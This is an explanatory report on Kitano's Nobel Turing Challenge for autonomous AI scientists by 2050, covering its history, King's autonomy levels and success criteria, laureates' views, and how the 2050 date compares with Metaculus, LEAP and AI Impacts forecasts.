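# Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge: how it was received and what it means for AI forecasts

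## What the challenge asks for and how success would be judged

The Nobel Turing Challenge is a proposal to build, by 2050, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do scientific research largely on their own and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist who heads Sony Computer Science Laboratories in Tokyo, proposed it. The name refers to the prize and to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The organisers use "AI scientist" to mean a system that forms a hypothesis, plans and runs an experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. Autonomy is the share of that work the system does without human decisions.

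A challenge like this is useful to forecasters only if people can tell when someone has met it. Kitano and his co-organiser Ross King have described success in several ways since 2016, and the descriptions are not fully consistent.

### Three starting dates

Kitano set out the idea in two articles in the spring of 2016. The English one, *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (Kitano, 2016), called for an AI system that could make major discoveries in the biomedical sciences, worthy of a Nobel Prize "and far beyond". He chose biomedicine because more than a million papers appeared each year, many of them ambiguous or contradictory, and no one could read them all. Kitano set no deadline in this article and mentioned 2050 only in a passage on robot football.

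In the Japanese article, published in March 2016, Kitano proposed to develop, by 2050, an AI that makes scientific discoveries of Nobel class or higher. The article seems to be the earliest text that attaches the 2050 deadline to the science goal. Japan's Cabinet Office later reprinted it in *ビジョナリーからの提案* ("Proposals from Visionaries"), a dossier by Kitano (北野), Kobayashi (小林) and colleagues.

Kitano had already used 2050 as the target year for RoboCup, the robot football competition he helped found in the 1990s. RoboCup aims to field a team of autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the World Cup champions by then. In the Japanese article, he compared the two goals and argued that both are valuable mainly for the technology people develop while pursuing them. RoboCup had already produced such technology. A Cornell University team's work led to Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company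 that Amazon bought in 2012, and rescue robots from the competition went to the ruins of the World Trade Center and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Kitano did not derive 2050 from a trend or an estimate of the difficulty, either in 2016 or later. Forecasters should therefore read it as a target meant to rally researchers, chosen when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was among the newest results he could cite.

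The next step was a workshop in London in February 2020, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the start of the challenge to that meeting. King, who works at the University of Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, built the first robot scientist. The London meeting is also listed as the first Nobel-Turing workshop in a schedule from the Swedish research programme WASP (2024), whose planners copied its format of discussions and breakout sessions for a second meeting near Stockholm in October 2023. The idea had reached the United States military by October 2020, when a speaker from the Office of Naval Research Global presented a "Nobel Turing Initiative" with the same 2050 date in a webinar that the Federal Laboratory Consortium listed as *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020). The project did not get its present name or its fullest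 statement until June 2021, when Kitano (2021) published *Nobel Turing Challenge*.

This history explains why sources disagree about the challenge's age. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of a *Nature* feature from October 2025, dates it to 2016 and describes Kitano as using a name that neither of his articles from that year contains. The Manila Times (2024) dates it to 2021. The idea dates from 2016 and the name from 2021, while King's date marks the start of an organised effort. For anyone who wants to score 2050 as a long-range target, the starting date is March 2016.

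### The mission and its two goals

The mission of 2021 is to develop AI scientists that can carry out research autonomously "to make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The restriction to biomedicine has gone, although Kitano would still begin there, with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. He splits the mission into two goals:

1. An AI scientist that does research highly autonomously and makes discoveries at scale.
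2. An AI scientist that makes strategic choices about what to study, and that can explain the value of a discovery, the methods and reasoning behind it, and its applications and social implications.

Kitano puts no number on "at scale". The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where he leads a research unit, gave one in *When robots become researchers*, a web article about the paper. It reported that he expected AI scientists to raise the rate of discovery more than tenfold in around half a century. That would be about 2070, two decades after the mission's date, so the first Nobel-class discovery and the transformation of science are separate predictions.

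Kitano found it hardest to specify how a system would choose what to study. He expected laboratories to become automated first and autonomous later, with a semi-autonomous stage in between, in which people say what to investigate and the system works out how. His example of a workable instruction is to find a set of procedures that turns one given type of body cell into another. "Cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. After that stage, the system would decide for itself what to investigate next, by a mechanism that Kitano said was "yet to be seen". He also doubted that autonomy could ever be complete, because the owner's intentions will influence how the system runs. The mission therefore asks for high autonomy, but it does not define how much autonomy counts as high.

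King and Kitano judged the autonomy of King's robot Adam differently. Adam worked on baker's yeast, looking for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed the yeast had but could not trace to a gene. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. ItChose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis before choosing again, a cycle engineers call a closed loop. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously in this way. Kitano called Adam and its successor Eve, which screened drugs for neglected diseases, "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail.

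The two men agree about what Adam did but differ over which decisions count. King's survey includes a scale from 0 to 5 for such systems. A level 3 system chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, but people have fixed the question and the range of experiments. A level 4 system frames subsidiary questions and conducts a whole programme of research inside a broad domain. A level 5 system identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods without human intervention in the discovery process. Adam fits level 3 because it could choose only within one family of yeast-growth experiments. Kitano's second goal requires at least level 4 and, on a strict reading of "strategic choices", level 5.

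King also separates autonomy from importance. A level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. A Nobel-class result from a machine would therefore not be enough to meet the challenge.

### What the prize stands for

No AI can win a Nobel Prize under the present rules. Scientific American notes that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. When half of the 2024 chemistry prize recognised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, it went to the people behind the system. Kitano calls the prize a symbolic target, chosen to inspire and to provoke argument. He wants a machine that makes discoveries continuously, and he says explicitly that one discovery would not be enough. The goal does not require AI to make all or even most major discoveries, but some of its discoveries must reach Nobel level.

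Even as a symbol, the Nobel Prize implies a standard of importance. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told the journalist who wrote the feature that he considers three criteria for the science prizes: a discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further scientific understanding. A committee needs time to judge the last two because the evidence comes from what other scientists do afterwards. Kitano describes the same difficulty for machines. Some findings look minor until later ones reveal their worth, and he concedes that no rigid method exists for estimating a discovery's significance. He warns that citation counts may favour short-term popularity. An AI scientist could therefore make a Nobel-class discovery in 2048 that nobody recognises as one until 2060. This would miss the literal goal of "win a Nobel Prize by 2050" but meet the symbolic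 one, although no one could confirm that at the deadline.

Kitano offers one test that doesn't require waiting to see how a discovery is regarded in the long run. He would consider the challenge "practically achieved" when the Nobel committee has been alerted to possible confusion over a potential recipient's identity. His model is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although no one had met its author. A developer could give an AI scientist a similar persona, with publications and a researcher's identification number, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was human. Kitano links this to the Feigenbaum test, a variant of Turing's test in which experts in a field try to tell a machine from a human specialist.

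Others have described a stronger version of the test. OIST wrote of an AI that wins the prize without the judges realising it is not human, and the abstract of a talk at Oxford, *The Nobel Turing Challenge*, raises the possibility that the committee might honour an AI "without noticing". In the 2021 paper, a warning to the committee is enough, even without an award.

The confusion test has obvious gaps as a rule for settling a forecast. Kitano does not say who would alert the committee or how the public would learn of it. A false alarm about a reclusive human scientist would seem to satisfy the wording. The test also measures whether a machine can pass for a scientist rather than whether it did the science. Kitano allows that AI scientists may discover things in ways unlike any human's, so a machine might exceed the goal without confusing anyone.

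### King's seven criteria

In his survey of August 2026, King proposes judging success by documentation rather than by whether an AI can pass for a human scientist. He restates the target as major discoveries, made highly autonomously "at a level comparable with or superior to the best human scientists". The organisers had already used similar wording in the background note to *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, by King, Kitano and colleagues, which grew out of the 2023 workshop. King then lists seven criteria for judging whether anyone has reached the target.

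| Criterion | Evidence that King asks for | What experts would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine novelty | A search of papers, preprints, patents, databases and the model's own sources, plus a record begun before the result was known | Whether a new combination of known facts amounts to a new idea |
| Causal machine contribution | A record showing that the system contributed the decisive idea and did not retrieve it | Which idea was decisive |
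| Documented autonomy | A complete log of human interventions | How much each intervention mattered, and which level is high enough |
| Compelling evidence | Experiment, observation or formal proof | Whether experimental data support a claim of that breadth |
| Independent verification | Replication at other sites and by other methods, or an independently checked proof | Whether the replications are truly independent |
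| Faithful communication | A report of the result with its limitations, ideally with a test of whether scientists work better after learning from it | Whether the explanation reflects the reasoning and evidence behind the result |
| Repeatability | Success on more than one problem | How many problems, and how different from one another |

An outside auditor could check most of the middle column. Laboratories can repeat an experiment, proof-checking software can verify a formal proof, and a search can turn up an earlier paper with the same idea. King also wants the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and the human contributions fixed and recorded before anyone knows the answer. A company that announced a great discovery and reconstructed the machine's role afterwards would not meet this standard. A system would also fail if experts had repaired its reasoning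 along the way without disclosing it.

A project could hardly pass both King's test and Kitano's confusion test, because the Nobel committee could see from a complete public log of the work that a machine had done it.

Two fair-minded panels could read the same log and disagree about the right-hand column. King counts replacing a reagent bottle as a trivial intervention and supplying the key insight as a disqualifying one, but much real collaboration falls between these extremes. A scientist who rejects nine of a system's ten hypotheses and funds the tenth has contributed something, but the criteria don't specify how much. King asks for a "clearly documented high autonomy level" without saying whether level 4 would be enough.

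Importance is even harder to judge. It is missing from the list of seven, although King says elsewhere in the survey that a qualifying discovery must be important as well as new. A longer grid in the same survey does include significance, with independent experts' assessments and the discovery's later effect on science as the evidence. This is close to what Nordén described and involves the same delay.

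King also accepts formal proof as evidence on a par with experiment, so a mathematical discovery could count, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and "Nobel quality" has no settled meaning there. Anyone forecasting whether AI will meet the challenge by 2050 has to decide in advance whether a theorem qualifies, because the answer could move the expected date by years.

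## What scientists and AI researchers have said about the goal

Few people who comment on the challenge have a test as precise as King's in mind. They argue about what a discovery requires and whether a machine could meet those requirements, and some ask whether people should want machines to make discoveries.

### Discovery as search

Kitano argues that the goal is feasible because discovery is a kind of search. He adopts the view of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that scientists are problem solvers, and applies it to two Nobel Prizes. Shinya Yamanaka, who won the medicine prize in 2012, searched biological data for factors that might reprogram ordinary body cells, then used experiments to find the four that worked. Hideki Shirakawa's work on plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern used far too much of a chemical and a thin film formed. Kitano treats the accident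 as a random step that took the search outside its normal range.

A machine could search much more widely than human scientists, who favour hypotheses that look likely to matter. Kitano wants an AI scientist to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whatever their apparent importance, and expects some to lead to major discoveries. He models this approach on the history of game programs. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players with massive computing and, in AlphaGo's case, machine learning, although early AI researchers had thought chess too complex for brute force. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games and became stronger.

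Kitano concedes three differences between science and games, and has an answer to each:

- **Size.** Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but the space of hypotheses is open-ended and may be infinite. He would narrow the space at first by testing only hypotheses about molecular mechanisms.
- **Precision.** A program knows a Go position exactly, while scientific papers contain errors, gaps and even fabrications. He would have the system keep several rival bodies of knowledge, each consistent in itself, and revise their probabilities as data arrive.
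- **Cost.** Testing a hypothesis usually takes an experiment, which is slower and more expensive than evaluating a move. He relies on automation, and cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercially available robots could handle 86–89% of the experimental protocols.

The time that experiments take may be the hardest of the three to overcome. Lissmatz (2026), in *Kan datorn ersätta labbet?* ("Can the computer replace the lab?"), describes the work of Oleksandra Chabanovska, who grows heart tissue at the University of Rostock. Her samples come from planned heart operations, so a postponed operation disrupts her whole week. The samples stay usable for a couple of hours at most. Preparing them takes three hours and growing them takes weeks, and a better search algorithm would not shorten either step.

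It could reduce the number of experiments, however. King cites a 2025 screen of combinations of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, in which an algorithm chose the tests and made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments. But people had chosen the drugs, the cells and the question. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, found this pattern throughout their field. Researchers set the objective, narrowed the search to where they assumed a good answer lay, and often glossed over how much work that had taken. King's robot Adam, for example, searched among deletions of only 15 yeast genes.

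Kitano anticipates the objection that asking the right question matters more than searching for answers. He replies that a major discovery may depend on findings that looked minor at first, so scientists who pursue only promising questions may stop before they reach it. This is a good argument against relying on human taste, but it leaves open how a machine should choose where to look. A program can score a finished game of Go with almost no computation, but an AI scientist has no comparable way to tell whether a finding matters. Kitano accepts that resources will limit any search and that how to sample the space of hypotheses remains a research problem.

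In August 2026 King still counted choosing important questions among the strengths of human scientists. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize and uses AI heavily in his laboratory, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that asking the right questions would become much harder than finding the answers. Few of these people now doubt that machines can search a space of possibilities that people have defined, but they disagree about whether machines can define that space themselves.

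### Prediction without understanding

A machine that searches well might still be unable to explain why its answers are right. Inga Strümke of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology raised this problem in an interview with the news agency AFP, published in Daily Sabah's *Can AI really win a Nobel Prize?* (2024). She called AlphaFold's more than 200 million predicted protein structures "extremely useful" but said that they "don't teach us anything about microbiology". In her view, science tries to understand the universe, and a correct guess is not enough, though she did not say that machines could never do science.

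The following week, AlphaFold's makers shared the chemistry prize, which shows that predictions without explanations can earn a Nobel Prize. Strümke's objection is therefore a bigger problem for Kitano's second goal, which requires an AI scientist to explain its reasoning, than for his first. Kitano has accepted part of the objection. In *Proposals from Visionary Council* (Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues), the English version of the Japanese government dossier, he wrote that people might not be able to understand a machine's discoveries until someone or something simplified them.

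Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 medicine prize for controlling nerve cells with light, sees a use for answers that people don't yet understand. He said in Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (6 December 2026) that once people know something is understandable, they can take the time to understand it. He also said that he understands things by putting them into his own words.

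King would settle the matter by experiment, using a standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie. The test is whether people perform better after a machine has taught them what it learned than after studying the data alone. A 2018 experiment met this standard on a small scale. Participants could not reliably work out a rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the definition a program had learned.

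Research on neural networks gives Strümke's worry some support. Scientific American describes a study in which an AI model predicted how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the physical laws governing its motion. In another study, an AI tool learned to find its way through New York City but could not produce an accurate map of the streets. Both results show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of understanding, but they do not show that machines cannot find laws. King's survey cites BACON, a program described in 1987 that was designed to look for equations. It rediscovered the forms of well-known scientific laws by searching numerical data for constant ratios and products.

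Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, draws a broader lesson from the two studies. He argues that AI systems know the world only through data and will struggle to pose new questions without experience of their own. He agrees that AI can accelerate science, but considers it hype to claim that a machine will make Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists.

King's survey contains a partial reply to Kambhampati. Scientific problems are narrow, so a system needs to know the relevant science but not most of what people know about everyday life. Another partial reply comes from Yaghi's group, which described its crystal chemistry to ChatGPT and got mostly obvious suggestions, but also a few that the chemists "would never have thought about". This is evidence that AI can give new answers, whereas Kambhampati was talking about new questions. He was also speaking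 in 2025, before some of the progress that impressed the laureates a year later.

Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, thinks the missing ability is meta-reasoning, the evaluation and adjustment of one's own reasoning. A system with this ability could judge which experiments were likely to give the best results and revise its theories in light of new findings. She thinks large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have taken attention away from such work. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if that continues, but thinks a billion dollars of public money for fundamental research would bring them closer.

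King agreed in August 2026 that the gap was still there. He wrote that AI systems do not consistently distinguish what they know from what they infer or what merely sounds plausible. But he thinks engineers have already automated the individual components of science, and that the main remaining task is to combine them.

### Recognising an important result

Several Nobel laureates think the difficulty comes later, when someone has to recognise that a result matters. Grove interviewed five of them around the 2026 meeting in Lindau, Germany, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists. Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014, told him that a creative scientist has to recognise which findings are worthwhile and then show how they will change science. Hell compared an AI without human guidance to Leif Erikson, who reputedly reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus but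 did not change the world.

Hell's comparison combines two jobs that a forecaster should separate: persuading other scientists, and picking the one valuable result out of thousands. People could do the persuading for a machine without taking over its discovery, because King's criteria depend on who supplied the decisive idea, and a human advocate need not have supplied it. If a person picked out the valuable result, however, the machine's claim to the discovery would be much weaker.

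Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, is even more sceptical. He complains that people take what AI models produce from scientific papers as absolute truth, although some of it is wrong or invented. He also says big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something beyond the hypothesis. Kitano's answer is that an AI scientist could deliberately test extreme conditions, such as a concentration a thousand times higher or lower than usual, and so produce accidents like the one in Shirakawa's laboratory. But Shirakawa also noticed that the film was worth pursuing, which supports Hell's view.

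Yaghi's own experience supports both sides. His field used to need three to ten years to create a crystal that could take carbon dioxide out of the air. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half about its chemistry and the accuracy checks it needed. Within two weeks, after three rounds of experiments, the group had a material more crystalline than any previously reported. Yaghi still believes that people will keep their advantage in creativity and judgement, and he does not expect AI to matter more than humans in prizewinning research during his lifetime. The case is strong evidence that AI can speed up work on a problem that experts have already defined, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose the problem.

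Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who won the chemistry prize in 2013, expects far more of AI than the doubters do. He has seen it go from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, thinks AI might eventually run entire research programmes without human input, particularly if someone put it in a robot. He thinks it might also take on questions as large as how life began. Both are optimistic because AI is improving quickly, while the doubters argue from a description of what great scientists do. In Grove's account, neither Levitt nor Mello explains how a system would come to judge what is important.

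Even Levitt has reason to check what AI tells him. People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) reports that he asked a chatbot for four noodle restaurants in Hangzhou, set off on foot, and found that it had invented them all. Georg Nagel, who shared the 2026 medicine prize with Deisseroth, insists that people must interpret AI's answers and check whether they are true. In 송 (2026), *노벨상 수상자들이 본 AI 과학혁명* ("The AI scientific revolution as Nobel laureates see it"), three other laureates expect AI to help solve hard problems, but they want people to establish cause and effect and to control the research. This advice makes sense for the systems of 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2050 because laboratories and software can take over much of the checking.

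### Whether the goal is desirable

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, question the goal for other reasons. According to Scientific American, they argued in a 2024 article that over-reliance on AI has already begun to introduce more errors into science. They also warned that AI could crowd out other approaches, so that scientists "produce more but understand less". This could happen even if researchers solved every technical problem.

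One young scientist at Lindau told Grove that early-career researchers felt under pressure to let AI generate hypotheses and then test them, even though riskier research might have been more productive. Because the models share data and algorithms, different teams often ended up with similar questions. Yaghi was less worried because he thinks AI won't change whether scientists are complacent or creative. King takes the danger more seriously. He points out that training a model to predict existing scientific text rewards agreement with that text, so developers would have to deliberately create diversity through different training data, methods and built-in critics.

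Messeri also fears for junior scientists, because AI is taking over tasks they used to learn from while research and university budgets are shrinking. Levitt, despite his enthusiasm, conceded to Grove that if "an old guy with AI" can do the work of a research team, laboratories will need fewer doctoral students and may fail to train the next generation of scientists. King says a researcher who has never analysed raw data may not notice when an automated analysis is misleading, yet people are most likely to have to step in when something unusual happens. He would redesign scientific training rather than preserve inefficient work for its own sake.

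Although King co-organises the challenge, he also warns of two risks if it succeeds. A defective model or dataset could spread the same hidden mistake through thousands of results, which he calls the "industrialisation of error". Because advanced AI science needs computing power, data and automated laboratories, a few states, companies and universities could also control the most important discoveries. He recommends public investment in shared laboratories and computing. He also thinks automation could reduce error if people used it to check published work. His robot Eve has helped test claims from the cancer literature, and the experiments produced significant evidence that 43 of them were repeatable.

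These objections affect a forecast only if people act on them, for example if funders or journals restrict autonomous research. They do not directly concern whether AI could make a Nobel-class discovery.

### Support from the Japanese government

Kitano presented the same concentration of power to the Japanese government as a reason to invest. He and his colleagues wrote in their dossier that the first country or company to automate discovery would gain an overwhelming advantage. Kitano was a member of the Visionary Council, which advised on goals for the Moonshot Research and Development Program, a state scheme for ambitious research. He proposed the Nobel goal, with its 2050 deadline, as one of the programme's missions.

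Records from 2019 show that Kitano was closely involved. He supplied a paper on the design of the programme for the council's third meeting, whose agenda Japan's Cabinet Office published as *Visionary Council on the Moonshot Research and Development Program (Third Meeting)* (2019). That December he presented the council's work at an international symposium, in *Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals* (Kitano, 2019). He was influential, but the council had also received about 1,800 proposals from the public.

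Japan's government adopted a milder version of the goal in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*, which is mainly about robots that learn and work alongside people. One of its targets for 2050 is an automated system that "aims to discover impactful scientific principles and solutions". This target drops the Nobel standard, and a system could aim at such discoveries without making any. A research project under this goal, *Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers*, has an intermediate target for 2030, which is a system that looks for scientific principles and solutions for specific problems.

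Yoshitaka Ushiku of the company Omron Sinic X leads another Japanese project with Nobel ambitions. It is partly government-funded, and he hopes that by 2050 its robots will produce results that might deserve the prize. Technology Networks' *Could an AI Win the Nobel Prize?* describes how his team asked scientists to wear head-mounted cameras and linked the video to their laboratory notes, so that an AI could learn from real work at the bench. This method partly supplies the experience that Kambhampati finds missing. Ideally, Ushiku would still have people set the overall direction. Government funding makes progress more likely, but the government's choice of this goal isn't evidence that it is achievable.

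### A human standard for machine science

In their 2020 review of automated chemistry, Coley and colleagues mentioned Kitano's challenge but were wary of comparing machine discovery with Turing's test. They argued that machines tend to make different kinds of discovery from people, and that the best systems will do what people cannot do easily or safely. They cited Turing's remark that nobody should slow down an aeroplane because a human would lose a race against it. Their doubt applies more to Kitano's test of whether a machine can pass for a human scientist than to his wider aim, since he also hopes for a new form of science.

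They also observed that chemists now find some automated discoveries less significant because the work has come to look routine. Yaghi expects a similar change in what wins a Nobel Prize. A new material with a magnificent property could once lead to a prize, but he expects AI to produce many such materials and future prizes to go to people whose work has a major effect on society. For a forecast, this means an AI scientist in 2050 might match the prizewinning chemistry of 2016 and still fall short of the Nobel standard by then.

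### How much weight opinion can bear

These views cannot show what share of scientists think the goal is feasible. About 70 laureates attended the Lindau meeting, according to Lissmatz, and Grove quotes five. Journalists choose people who are available and have something striking to say, and for an article on whether AI could win a Nobel Prize, they need both believers and doubters.

Some of those quoted also have a stake in the answer. Kitano and King organise the challenge. Sam Rodriques, who told Scientific American that fully autonomous AI science was inevitable, runs FutureHouse, a laboratory trying to build it. Gil has long worked on the kind of research that she says needs more money. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to the arguments than to how confident the speakers are. The laureates have less obvious interests and know what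 prizewinning research involves, but they are not necessarily experts on how fast AI will improve.

King has become more optimistic about the goal. In October 2024 he told AFP that AI was far from producing a Nobel-worthy scientist and would have to become "much more intelligent". By August 2026 he was describing progress towards the challenge as ahead of schedule. Finding out whether other experts have changed their views as much would require asking a sample chosen in advance the same question more than once.

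## How the 2050 date compares with surveys and forecasts

Kitano set 2050 as a target to get researchers working on a hard problem, and it can serve that purpose even if they finish decades late. A forecast, by contrast, gives the probability of an event by a given date, so other people can score it afterwards. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04. Kitano attached no probability to 2050, so nobody can score the date this way.

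No large survey seems to have asked how likely AI is to meet the challenge by 2050. The closest questions differ from the challenge in the event they cover, how much human help they allow, or who decides whether it has happened.

### The nearest forecasts

The closest match to Kitano's challenge is *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

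The best source on expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month and repeats some old ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

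| Forecaster | Event | Autonomy required | Who decides | Date or probability | When made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | An AI wins a Nobel Prize | Enough for the AI to be the named winner | The Nobel institutions | Median June 2039; quartiles November 2029 and 2081 | June 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Better than strong professionals at non-physical work | The panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 | April–May 2026 |
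| LEAP experts | AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium problem | Help is enough | Clay Institute, plus five mathematicians on AI's share | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | August–September 2025 |
| Metaculus users | AI solves a Millennium problem independently | High | A peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 | June 2026 |
| Ross King | AI is good enough to win Nobel Prizes | High | No rule given | 10 or 50 years | October 2025 |
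| Sam Rodriques | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | Apparently high | No rule given | 2030 at the latest | October 2025 |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI and people make a Nobel-winning discovery | Low | No rule given | Within 12 months | May 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | No rule given | Two to three years | October 2026 |

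The median Metaculus forecast for an AI winning a Nobel Prize falls 11 years before Kitano's deadline, and the upper quartile falls 31 years after it. The forecasters therefore gave an AI between a 50% and a 75% chance of winning by 2050. Winning the prize is harder than meeting the challenge in one respect, because the Nobel institutions would first have to change rules that exclude machines. That may explain part of the 13.6% probability the forecasters assigned to dates after 2199. It is easier in another respect, because one prize would be enough, while Kitano wants a machine that keeps making discoveries. The lower quartile looks too early, since it implies a one-in-four chance that the institutions would change their rules and honour a machine within three and a half years. The forecasts came from only 70 self-selected people.

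LEAP's figures for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute, which runs the panel, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

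The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters' estimate reaches 40% slightly earlier, in 2047.

These products are only approximate, because the medians being multiplied may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 100%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two probabilities gives 15%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 16%. Finding out how far the true figure is from 40% would require the individual answers.

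Meeting this definition of AGI is also different from making a Nobel-class discovery. A scientist at the 90th percentile will probably never win a Nobel Prize, and the definition leaves out physical work, including most laboratory bench work. Conversely, an AI scientist could transform one branch of chemistry while failing at law and accountancy. The 40% roughly indicates how soon experts expect very capable AI, but the chance of meeting Kitano's goal could be higher or lower.

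Another LEAP question includes a scenario that seems closer to the goal. In this "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts were asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for events, and their average answer was 23%. Forecasters should not treat this as a probability that AI will be curing cancer by 2030, because an expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario, and that most would not, would also have answered 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance. Readers discussed the error in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

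Wording mattered just as much in older surveys. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the group asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The answers are 69 years apart even though the two questions describe nearly the same outcome, so the 2047 forecast is poor support for Kitano's 2050 date despite being close to it.

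### Predictions by individuals

King told Scientific American in October 2025 that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was "if it will take 50 years or 10". That means 2035 or 2075, so King, a co-organiser of the challenge, was unsure whether anyone would meet the 2050 deadline. Rodriques expected a discovery by 2030 and thought the most promising areas were materials science or diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

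Clark made his prediction in a lecture at Oxford. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, he expected an AI system to work with humans on the discovery. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) is dated 22 May 2026, so the prediction is open until May 2027. Even then it will be hard to score, because someone may make the discovery in time but wait decades for the prize, and because Clark's wording places no limit on how much of the work people do. The prediction could therefore come true without showing much about autonomous AI scientists.

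In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in August 2025. He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This test has a big advantage over a Nobel Prize as a way to judge a discovery, because the importance of the answer is already known. But the testers would have to keep every later idea out of the training data and avoid asking a question that gives too much away, since seeing that gravity needed a new theory was part of Einstein's achievement.

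In early 2025 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* in response to claims by Clark and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might match or exceed Nobel laureates by 2026 or early 2027. Marcus thinks such predictions belong to a long line of hype, and he cited two earlier ones that failed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year. Marcus agreed that AI would help future laureates, but he highly doubted that it would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work on its own within a few years.

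Marcus also wrote that the AI of the time had no firm grasp of sound logic or originality. AI's mathematical work in late 2026 has made that objection out of date. His distinction between helping scientists and replacing them has held up better, and it applies to the mathematical work too.

### Two Millennium problems in 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the Millennium problems. A quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Optimists often cited Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half". One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making any serious contribution to them.

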